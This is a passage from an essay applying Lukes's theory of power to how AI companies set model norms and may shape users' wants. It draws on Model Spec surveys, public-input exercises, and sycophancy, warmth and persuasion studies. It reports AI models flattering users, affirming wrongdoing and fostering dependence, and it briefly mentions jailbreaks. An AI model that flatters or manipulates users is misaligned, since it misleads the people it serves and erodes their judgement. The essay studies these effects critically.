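People may be silent about AI norms out of inertia, but inertia can still involve power. Lukes quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who objected to the assumption that cultural continuity needs no explanation, since in each generation somebody has to teach, bribe or bully people into the old values. With AI norms, somebody at the company sets the defaults that inert users leave alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful". A user who never changes the settings follows the company's choice, but the company may not have changed what she wants. If it hasn't, her inertia is not evidence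 of the third dimension of power.

### Scott's objection

The political scientist James Scott thought that subordinate people who appear to consent are usually acting. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he drew mostly on studies of slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and stratified peasant societies. People in these conditions performed deference in front of their masters, and Scott calls the record of these performances the public transcript. They said what they thought in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, and Scott calls this the hidden transcript. They also criticised the powerful openly but in disguise, through rumours, songs, jokes and folktales. A historian who reads only the public transcript will conclude that these people approved of their subordination.

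Scott distinguishes a thick theory of false consciousness, in which subordinates believe in the values that justify their position, from a thin one, in which they only think the social order is natural and inevitable. He rejects both for the societies he studied. Slaves and peasants imagined a world without their masters, or one with the positions reversed. They rebelled fairly often and almost always failed, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

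Lukes treats this as the most plausible rival to his own view. He accepts that Scott has explained a great deal of apparent compliance, but denies that Scott has shown that power never shapes people's beliefs. Scott's cases come from societies that relied on open coercion, and Scott remarks that coercion tends to make people less likely to comply willingly, because someone who obeys under threat needs no further reason to obey. If so, he studied the societies where power was least likely to shape people's beliefs. Where no evidence survives of what people said or did in private, Scott advises reading their compliance as tactical, which assumes what is in dispute. Lukes also sees no reason to choose between pretending to accept a role and believing in it, since the same person may do both. And Scott concedes that Gaventa's study of the Appalachian miners supports both the thick theory and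 the thin one.

AI users have their own hidden transcript. They rephrase a request after a refusal, tell a model to drop its caveats, check its answers elsewhere, move to a rival product or complain to friends. Some use jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Anthropic gives its model supplementary instructions about jailbreaking techniques, so it evidently expects them. But a workaround shows only that someone wants to get past a norm, not that the norm harms her. If she wants help with a scam, for example, the norm protects other people.

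Scott's explanation of silence depends on fear, so it fits AI users less well. A slave hid his opinions because his master could have him whipped, but a ChatGPT user who attacks the Model Spec on social media risks very little. She also has little reason to resist the balance norm covertly, because she can ask for a partisan answer, although doing so doesn't change the default for other people.

A chatbot is also a poor place for a hidden transcript, since the company may be able to read what users type. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 people, who on the whole disagreed that their conversations with chatbots like ChatGPT would remain private. People who expect the company to see their chats may take their complaints elsewhere, so a developer that looked for dissatisfaction only in its own logs could miss much of it.

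### What surveys measure

To interpret the silence that remains, it would help to know whether people realise that AI systems follow written norms, whether they approve of those norms and whether they feel able to change them. These are separate questions, because someone may approve of the balance norm without knowing that anybody wrote it, or know the Spec well, dislike it and see no point in objecting. Several recent surveys cover related questions, and their results are easy to mistake for answers to these three.

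*When Should I Trust This?* asked people how believable, accurate, trustworthy and biased they found chatbots' answers, how often they checked them and whether chatbots gave them enough information to judge. A person could answer all of this without knowing that the Model Spec exists. Someone who rates the answers as biased may be objecting to a norm or to a failure to follow one. Respondents in the privacy survey agreed that they worried about not understanding what AI can do. This suggests that knowledge of the rules is patchy too, though understanding a system's abilities differs from knowing who governs its behaviour.

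The most prominent figure on approval comes from an exercise that OpenAI published in August 2025, and it is easy to misread. OpenAI's headline was that participants largely agreed with the Spec, but the company did not ask them to read it. Each of the roughly 1,000 participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts, with four possible replies to each, and ranked the replies by personal preference. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

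The 80% figure therefore measures how closely people's preferences among replies match one AI model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced its reading. A model trained on what people like might agree with them even where the Spec gives no guidance. The size of the figure also depends on how OpenAI counted agreement. The company lists pairwise preferences among the study's limitations. If the 80% refers to pairs of replies, two people ranking at random would already agree on about half of them.

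Still, this is better evidence of approval than silence, because participants saw alternatives side by side, which ordinary users rarely do. OpenAI found high agreement with its principles on honesty, fairness and objectivity, which is mildly reassuring about the balance norm. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The results don't show whether people liked objective replies for reasons of their own or had already grown used to them.

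What people say about their own condition can also mislead. Lukes cites an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a health survey found that 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although the women were significantly more deprived in health and nutrition. Sen could tell that the widows' answers were misleading because there was separate evidence about their health. It is hard to think of a similar way to check whether a two-sided account of a court ruling has served its reader well.

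### Resignation

Some people who know about a norm and dislike it may say nothing because they think objecting is useless. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe a similar state of mind about personal data in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They write that digital resignation arises when people want to control the information that digital companies hold about them but feel unable to. They call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper adds that feeling powerless about privacy can discourage people from acting, alone or together. She refers to the anthropologists Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who described cultivating resignation as a corporate strategy against collective action.

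The 300 people in the later chatbot survey fit part of this description. They gave the statement that online companies collect too much personal information an average rating of 74.9, while the researchers had expected between 50 and 60. They worried about misuse of their data and did not trust that their chats were private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* describes their answers as part of a longer rise in Americans' concern about data privacy. Resignation also requires people to feel that they can do nothing about the problem, so concern and distrust alone are not enough.

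Resigned people still want something different, so they fit Tilly's fifth and sixth answers rather than the fourth, and they have a grievance that Bachrach and Baratz could have looked for. If Draper and Turow are right that resignation is rational, resigned people have judged their own position correctly.

One way resignation could become a case for Lukes is if people wrongly believe they can't change anything and someone with power encouraged that belief. A user might want some say over the balance norm but assume that she can have none. She is nearly right about what she can do alone. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final text. But it also says that many changes have followed public feedback, through forms, published criticism and organised public input. A large group of users might therefore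 achieve something that no single user could, but the group will never form if each user concludes from her own weakness that the group would be helpless too.

People may also be silent because they stop wanting a say. The social theorist Jon Elster compares this to the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks this adjustment happens without the person noticing, and that rulers could not plausibly produce it on purpose. Lukes sees no good reason why manipulation could not produce it, and adds that power can influence desires without anyone intending it. But he agrees with Elster that we should not assume that those who benefit from resignation caused it. On this account, a user who wanted a say in 2023 and no longer cares in 2026 may be a case of the third dimension, but only if the company's conduct helped to end her interest. She may instead have become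 more concerned about other things.

### Who chooses the questions

AI companies have sometimes asked the public what their systems should do. In an early exercise over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked statements about making AI safe for the public and submitted their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. OpenAI had agreed to take part in a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings, but this did not commit it to act on them.

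Anthropic went further with the same organisation later that year. Its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, answered the invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could vote on existing rules or add new ones. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents the exercise as part of a method for training models on public input, arguing that existing models tend to reflect the values of a limited part of society. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public's rules performed as well as the original or better. It also points out that the process amounts to majority rule, since the winning principles govern the model even for users who voted against them.

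The exercise changed rather little in the product. Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. When the company rewrote the constitution, outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped, ITPro reports. Their help is not evidence of what the public accepts, although experts may well write better norms than a vote would produce.

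OpenAI's 2025 exercise covered a wider geographic area but gave participants less room to raise issues. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the four replies to cover different realistic opinions. GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria for a good reply, but only for the prompts they were shown.

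OpenAI also controlled how it used the answers. It tried two ways of turning them into amendments to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between participants and the Spec, proposed new wording and tested whether it raised agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked the changes against participants' written reasons. Internal reviewers then decided on the proposals. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it admits that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

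OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, lists the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience regardless of the politician, party or topic, provided the content does not exploit the traits of particular people or groups to manipulate them. It declined to allow more tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting. It also deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, which had wide support and which it already intended to allow in principle.

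Dahl's method can handle these outcomes. The participants and OpenAI disagreed about tailored political content, and OpenAI prevailed. It had reasonable grounds, since participants judged single replies, and a reply that looks harmless in one conversation can do harm across millions. OpenAI announced erotica two months later, but this is a poor example of public influence because the company had already planned what the participants were asking for.

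Whoever chooses the questions exercises power in Bachrach and Baratz's second dimension, by deciding which issues participants can raise. A participant who ranks four replies about politics can influence the wording of a rule, but she cannot use her ranking to propose that an elected body write the rule or that OpenAI publish the objections it rejects. OpenAI also says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely it is to adopt a change to that rule, so the public has the least influence over the rules that nobody can override.

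The 2023 exercise shows why the format matters. Participants who could submit their own statements brought up regulation and governance, which concern who should hold power over AI. OpenAI's pre-selected prompts gave people no comparable chance to raise such issues. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* makes the related criticism that in earlier participatory work, people provide input but have no power over the model's final configuration.

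None of this requires bad faith, since few volunteers would read a document as long as the Model Spec, and concrete examples draw out opinions that abstract questions miss. Bachrach and Baratz would still require a grievance, and the demand for regulation in 2023 is only a rough substitute for one. It shows that people had opinions about governance when asked, but not that the people OpenAI surveyed in 2025 wanted to raise the same issue and could not.

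### Silence that the third dimension could explain

If every silent user learned that a company rule produces the two-sided answer, and was given a binding vote on that rule, people who had been working around it, or tolerating it because the service was useful, could vote against it. Resigned users would speak up too, though the vote would matter more to them than the information. Power may have kept any of these people quiet without shaping what they wanted.

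Other users would object if they knew there was a rule. Their silence comes from ignorance, and it counts as an effect of the third dimension only if somebody's power kept them ignorant. OpenAI publishes the Spec, so it cannot fairly be accused of hiding the rule, but it could do more to inform users when they read an answer. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes survey statements that separate these cases for another norm. In one, chatbots should be as humanlike as possible even if users are not told that they were designed that way, and in another, only if users are told. A company could face the same choice about whether to tell users of a rule for political answers. If it kept the rule out of the conversation because it had reason to think many users would object, the omission would look like Lukes's kind of power. If hardly anyone would mind, leaving out a notice is an ordinary design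 decision.

The last group would keep the balance norm even if they were told about it and given a vote. Most of them may be right to. But some could have formed their idea of a fair answer from years of receiving balanced ones, and no longer expect a chatbot to say that one side has the better case. If they also lose something that matters to them, their silence is the best candidate for Lukes's third dimension of power, and evidence for it has to come from how using these products changes what people want.

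## How AI products can shape what people want from them

A critic who thinks a company shaped its users' acceptance of the balance norm needs evidence about what those users want from AI. Such evidence might show that they came to prefer one kind of answer, stopped wanting another, or grew to need the product. Some of the largest experiments measure opinions on public issues. They bear on Lukes's claim only indirectly, because a chatbot can change a user's opinion about the death penalty without changing what she wants from chatbots.

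Lukes gives several reasons why people accept the existing order, and each suggests a way an AI product could shape what people want. The product could keep them from seeing an alternative, make its behavior seem natural, or lead them to value what it gives them.

### Seeing no alternative

When a new user asks ChatGPT about a court ruling, she gets the default answer without seeing the others the model could have given, so she can judge only whether this one is good. If it is good enough, she asks her next question, and the default stays in place without anyone having to persuade her.

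*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar situation among people who wrote with an AI assistant that suggested opinionated text. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they saw. A writer can therefore approve every suggestion and still end up with an argument she would not have made alone. The study is not strictly causal, by its own account, and its strongest implications are for slanted assistants. OpenAI's balanced default favours neither party, though it leaves out verdicts.

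Changing a default also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working with an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. People who leave an error alone to save effort probably won't look for a way to change how a model talks about politics. But they still want the right answer, so the experiment helps explain why a default lasts but doesn't show whether it changes what anyone wants.

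Habit might shape what people want from AI products. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which people valued an option more after they had chosen it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Few people are likely to have had a settled view on how a chatbot should discuss court rulings before they used one, so their preferences about AI may be easy to form in this way. A user might accept the default because it is there, keep using it because it worked, and eventually regard it as what she prefers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape their later behaviour. These are general findings, and applying them to AI behaviour norms is a conjecture.

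Not every preference that grows with use is suspect. Elster separates adaptive preferences, like the fox's dislike of grapes it can't reach, from changes of mind that come from learning and experience. A user who tries partisan and even-handed answers and settles on the even-handed ones has learned something. If she prefers them only because she has never seen any other kind, her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. She can get a partisan answer by asking for one, but only if it occurs to her to ask.

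She could also discover what she prefers by trying a rival product, but only if the rivals differ, and on flattery they may not differ enough. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. On general requests for advice, the models affirmed what the user had done 47% more than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Someone who switched between these products would probably have met much the same tendency. The companies have since released newer models, so the figures describe the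 market of 2025.

If every company's AI product flatters its users, people can't choose one that doesn't, even though no single company took that choice away. Lukes would probably attribute this to structure rather than power, unless the companies could have acted together to change it.

### Seeming natural

Lukes draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to explain why people take an arrangement as natural. Bourdieu argued that domination is more effective when people mistake conventions for objective facts. Lukes also retells the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's case of an Indian woman who did heavy labour at a brick kiln. The kiln never promoted women or let them learn the skills open to men, and she regarded this as normal. Lukes complains, however, that words such as "socialisation" and "internalisation" too often conceal the lack of any explanation of how people come to accept such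 arrangements.

Researchers can adjust an AI model's manner directly, which makes one part of the process easy to observe. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector for the open model Llama-3.1-70B. The vector is a pattern added to the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. A multiplier, λ, set its strength. At λ = +1 the model was warm and sociable, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved normally. A person who only talks to one version has no reason to suspect that the others exist.

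Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. Someone who first used a chatbot in 2025 therefore probably met a warmer one than someone who started in 2023, and may assume that this is how AI normally talks.

The trial of these versions is slight evidence that people do generalise from one AI product to AI as a whole. Participants each talked to one version of one model, whose manner the researchers had set, and after four weeks their beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious had shifted. Believing that a norm is inevitable is a further step. To test for that belief, a researcher would have to ask users whether an assistant could behave otherwise, and compare people who know one product with people who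 know several.

Specialists, too, can find it hard to separate a technology from its makers' choices. The review *Characterizing the spiral*, on delusions associated with AI use, describes sycophancy as something that appears to be a characteristic of large language models in general. It also reports the hypothesis that training on human feedback introduced the trait inadvertently. If so, a trait that looks inherent to the technology comes from a training method that companies chose, though they did not intend the sycophancy.

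### Seeming beneficial: the approval-training loop

People may also accept a norm because they value what it gives them. Training can lead to this in AI products when users' approval shapes the model's behaviour, and that behaviour in turn shapes what users value.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, describe the usual training method. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text. It then collects people's judgements of the model's replies and trains a second model, the preference model, to predict which replies people like. Finally, the preference model scores the main model's replies, and the score serves as a reward, so the main model learns to produce replies that score well. These will include replies that agree with people, if people tend to like agreement.

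Users then get a more agreeable model. They enjoy it, come back and approve of its answers, and their approval may be used in the next round of training. So far, the company may simply be lucky in Barry's sense. The loop shapes what people want only if using the model makes them expect or need more agreement than before, and evidence that people like flattery does not show this.

Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that people like flattery from AI. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a person's quarrel, then read either a flattering AI reply or one that matched the general human view that the person was in the wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves more in the right, by about one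 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

Willingness to use the flattering model again is a want about AI itself, so it bears more closely on Lukes's claim than a change of opinion would. But participants reported it straight after a single conversation, so the result shows that flattery is attractive and leaves open whether the attraction grows. No company gained from the experiments, although one that sold the flattering model would gain if participants did use it again. The other person in the quarrel would probably lose, which complicates any account that considers only the user's interests.

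*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Students who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic tended to depend on it more and to have less autonomy. These are associations, and students who already depend on a tutor may see it differently from those who don't.

### What users approve of, and what training rewards

The next link in the loop is between what users approve of and what the training rewards. Sharma and colleagues first classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to false beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations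 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found higher approval for those with more potential to disempower users.

They also broke down the ratings for cases in which harm seemed to have occurred. When the transcript suggested that a user had acted or judged against her own values, the share of positive ratings fell well below average. When it suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, the share stayed above average. The method partly explains the first result, since the signs of harm often included expressions of regret. Even so, the contrast is what Lukes would lead us to expect, because people disapproved of harm they had noticed and approved where they had not noticed it. But these false beliefs were about users' own lives, not about how an assistant should behave.

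High ratings for disempowering replies need not mean that a preference model will reward them, and Sharma and colleagues tested this separately. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model pick the best. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have picked them more often as the number of samples grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and on these prompts it neither encouraged disempowerment much nor reliably discouraged it.

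The test weakens the simplest version of the loop, in which whatever users approve of goes directly into the model. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often also train on artificial data generated from written specifications or constitutions, although human feedback remains central. If a company's written norms forbid flattery but its models flatter anyway, it may have given user approval too much weight in training.

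The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most noticeably from around June 2025. A self-reinforcing loop would produce a rise like this, but so would a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more comfortable confiding in Claude. Sharma and colleagues decline to choose between these explanations.

### Wanting more and liking less

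The final link matters most to Lukes, and a laboratory task shows that people can absorb an AI system's tendencies. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an algorithm's answer. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed, and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with a biased algorithm made them more biased. The study measured judgements about faces rather than wants, and nobody gained from the change.

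Kirk and colleagues measured what people want from AI. They recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of several versions of their model, ranging from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as participants tired of the warm models and got used to the cold ones. But their attachment grew. The sadness they reported each week about conversations ending rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. Warm models also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Yet four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants'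 psychological and social health, and their sense that the AI understood them declined.

Kirk and colleagues explain this with a distinction from psychology between liking something and wanting to continue it. The two usually go together, but in this trial they diverged. The trial is stronger evidence that AI can shape what people want than any of the results on flattery, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's manner, followed people over time and asked what they wanted from AI.

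The trial is weaker evidence on acceptance of norms. A person who wants more companionship from AI may still object to how a company decides what its assistant says. Sadness also rose among people who used cold models, so part of the effect may come from talking to any chatbot every day. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, a reaction that resembles the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The trial used an open model, and nobody profited from the attachment it produced.

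The decline in liking is also evidence against the simplest account of the loop, in which people learn to value what they are given. If that were right, those who had used a warm model longest should like it most. Kirk and colleagues found the reverse, and they conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overstate people's long-term approval of such behaviour. A company that relied on ratings from brief encounters could therefore keep training for warmth that its regular users enjoyed less and less but still found hard to give up. Those users would fit Lukes's third reason poorly, because they no longer see the arrangement as especially beneficial and are closer to people who keep using something out of habit.

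Whether companies exploit this is harder to establish. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, notes that a commercial product may have an incentive to maximise engagement at the expense of users' flourishing. It treats the risks it infers from such incentives as hypotheses to check, separate from harms that researchers have observed.

### Changing opinions on other subjects

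Experiments on opinions are useful here as evidence of how AI products influence people and how long the effects last. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to favour one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without one. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they held its opinion.

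In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues report two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, Science News reports. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, participants moved about half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warnings did not prevent the shift, whether they came before or after the writing. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-written arguments, perhaps because participants were putting the biased view into words themselves.

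This agrees with the earlier result, though Naaman worked on both studies, so it is not an independent replication. Both surveys followed the writing task, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. The researchers chose the slant, and neither they nor a company gained from it. Still, the failure of the warnings suggests that telling users about an influence may not cancel it, so a company could disclose an AI norm in every answer and still shape what people think.

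*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on duration. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI or human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI persuaders moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

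The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

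In September 2026, the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants from these three experiments, who rated their attitudes again. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single persuasive conversation with AI therefore has a small lasting effect, but not enough to explain a stable attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT about politics every week could have the effect renewed each time, though the experiments did not test repeated persuasion over months.

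In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI had been told to encourage donations, and the charity benefited, but participants did not come to want anything different from AI.

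### Whether models favour their makers

An AI company could most directly persuade people to accept its norms by having its model produce arguments for them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that, if both sides of a political contest use the same AI systems, the companies that build them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will produce arguments for. The companies would have this power even if every campaign had equal access to the systems.

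Their experiments did not test this, since they compared persuaders on policies that the human debaters had selected. A test for AI norms would need two parts. Researchers would first ask several companies' models who should decide how AI discusses politics, and whether their own maker's rule is better than a rival's. If a model consistently favored its maker, that would show bias. Researchers would then randomly assign people to use these models for several weeks and afterwards ask which rules they would choose. The first part alone could show that the models were biased, but not that they had shaped what anyone wants.

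Training on text generated from a constitution could teach a model a company's reasons for its norms as well as the norms. The model might then repeat those reasons when a user asks, and so defend the company without being instructed to. This is a hypothesis about training. A developer could also reasonably say that explaining its rules is better than hiding them.

Suppose a user asks a model that follows the balance norm whether a private company should set the rules for political answers. The model would describe the case for and against, and so present support for OpenAI's authority as one of two reasonable positions. That may be the fairest available answer, but it is also more comfortable for OpenAI than a verdict against it, and the user cannot tell from the answer whether fairness or OpenAI's interest explains it.

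### Elster's objection and Lukes's reply

Even if the evidence were better, it would have to overcome Elster's doubt that rulers could produce resignation on purpose. He objects to Lukes's suggestion that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have, which he finds ambiguous. It could mean that rulers deliberately produce the desires, which would be a purposive explanation, or that the desires exist because they serve the rulers, which would be a functional one.

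He thinks the purposive explanation is implausible because resignation and willing acceptance are "essentially by-products", states that nobody can bring about intentionally because the attempt prevents them, as when someone tries hard to be spontaneous. On this view, a ruler who set out to make people content with their lot would prevent their contentment. As for the functional explanation, the fact that resignation benefits rulers does not explain how their subjects became resigned. Anyone who offers this explanation has to specify a feedback mechanism that leads from the benefit back to its cause.

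Lukes holds that manipulation could produce resignation and that power can shape desires unintentionally. He finds it far from obvious that conforming beliefs and desires are by-products in this sense, and he thinks there may be feedback mechanisms of the kind Elster asks for.

Lukes has the stronger argument about deliberate shaping. Elster's point is most convincing when people try to change themselves. I cannot decide to be naive, but somebody else may be able to keep me naive. In the writing experiments, researchers deliberately changed people's attitudes, even when participants were warned. Kirk and colleagues deliberately made a model warmer and found that people became more attached to it. None of these experiments made people resigned to a norm, so Elster could still be right that this cannot be done deliberately, but his general reason for thinking so looks weak.

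Lukes also cites John Stuart Mill, who believed that men had deliberately used "the whole force of education" to shape women's desires. In Mill's account, this shaping began in childhood, and a wife depended on her husband for every privilege. An AI company has no comparable hold over its users, most of whom learned what they value long before they used its product. If it shapes their wants at all, it probably does so in a narrower area, such as how they expect a machine to talk to them.

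The approval-training loop is a good candidate for the feedback mechanism. When a model flatters, users approve and return, which benefits the company, and their approval trains the model to keep flattering. This can happen without anyone planning it. The loop explains why models flatter, but Elster asked for an explanation of why people want what suits the powerful. The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides part of that explanation for companionship, since exposure increased people's wish for more of it.

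The loop explains acceptance of the balance norm much less well. Approval training should favour answers that agree with the user, so a committed Democrat would probably rate an answer higher if it blamed the court's conservative majority. OpenAI's norm discourages the model from giving the answer that approval alone would reward. If the company has shaped people's acceptance of this norm, it more likely did so by making the default familiar and leaving them to assume that this is how AI answers. So far, the evidence for those routes comes mostly from findings about other choices and beliefs.

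## What "real interests" could mean

Kirk and colleagues made people want more companionship from an AI model, but four weeks of that companionship did not noticeably improve their health. To call such a change domination, a critic has to show that it harmed one of their interests. People who have come to want what they are getting will not report the harm themselves, so the critic needs an account of their interests that goes beyond what they now say they want.

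A hypothetical example will help to compare the accounts. A woman has practised Spanish with an AI assistant most evenings for a year. The assistant praises whatever she writes and leaves most of her mistakes uncorrected. She took up Spanish for pleasure, though she sometimes talks of moving to Seville. She enjoys the sessions, rates them highly and wants nothing changed.

### Liberal, reformist and radical interests

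Lukes sorts views of people's interests into three, which he admits is extremely crude. The liberal takes people as they are and identifies their interests with the actual wants they show through political participation. The reformist also relates interests to wants, but thinks the political system gives some people's wants too little weight, and so also counts wants that people conceal or can express only indirectly. The radical thinks people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, and in such cases identifies their interests with what they would want if they were able to choose. Lukes pairs the liberal conception with Dahl's view of power, the reformist with Bachrach and Baratz's, and the radical with his own.

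A liberal would take the Spanish learner's high ratings as enough to establish her interests. A reformist would ask whether she has ever told a friend she wished somebody would correct her, or looked for a stricter setting and given up. A radical would suspect that a year of praise made her like praise, and would try to work out what she would want without it.

Lukes argues that the liberal conception of interests depends on value judgments, just as the radical one does. Saying that something is in your interests implies that you have a claim to it unless a weightier consideration overrides it, and saying that a policy is in your interests gives a reason for adopting it. So anyone who counts only the wants that people express has already judged which wants can support a claim. If the company defends its flattering assistant by citing the learner's ratings, it is reporting a fact and also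 judging that the ratings justify the flattery.

A liberal can still criticise the assistant. *Interests in Political Theory* (1983) discusses a definition by Brian Barry, whose account of luck and power Lukes and Haglund used. For Barry, a policy is in a person's interests if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, including what they may want later. The learner may want only praise tonight, but if she moves to Seville she will want to be understood there, and the assistant has done little to prepare her. To that extent, the flattery is already against her interests by Barry's definition, and a critic can say so without claiming that her present wants are false.

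### Choice under relative autonomy

Lukes developed his 1974 account of real interests by asking whether A has power over B when A overrides B's wishes but what A wants is in B's real interests. One answer he considered was that A has power over B only in the short term, because the power relation ends once B recognises those interests. The other was that B has a real interest in autonomy, so almost any control B resists is against B's interests. The second answer attracted him, but it would turn nearly all influence into power. He adopted the first, although it could seem to give paternalists a licence for tyranny. As a safeguard, he required that B, not A, identify B's real interests by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power. His example of such conditions was democratic participation.

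The safeguard is this account's main strength. If a company made the Spanish assistant strict against the learner's wishes, it could not justify this by citing its own theory of what is good for her. She would have to come to agree, at a time when the company no longer had power over what she thought.

But it is hard to say when a choice has become autonomous enough. Even if she stops using the assistant, her old teachers, her friends and the makers of rival products still influence what she expects from a lesson. If she could escape all these influences, little would remain of the person whose choice was supposed to matter. Early critics such as Ted Benton raised this problem, and Lukes later conceded that what counts as a real interest varies with the purpose of the explanation.

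On this account, it is therefore not yet clear whether automatic praise is against the learner's interests. To find out, she would need to spend some months away from it, ideally with a teacher who corrected her, and then choose freely between praise and correction. The praise was against her interests if she chose correction, but not if she went back to praise after its effect on her had worn off.

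### Basic needs and capabilities

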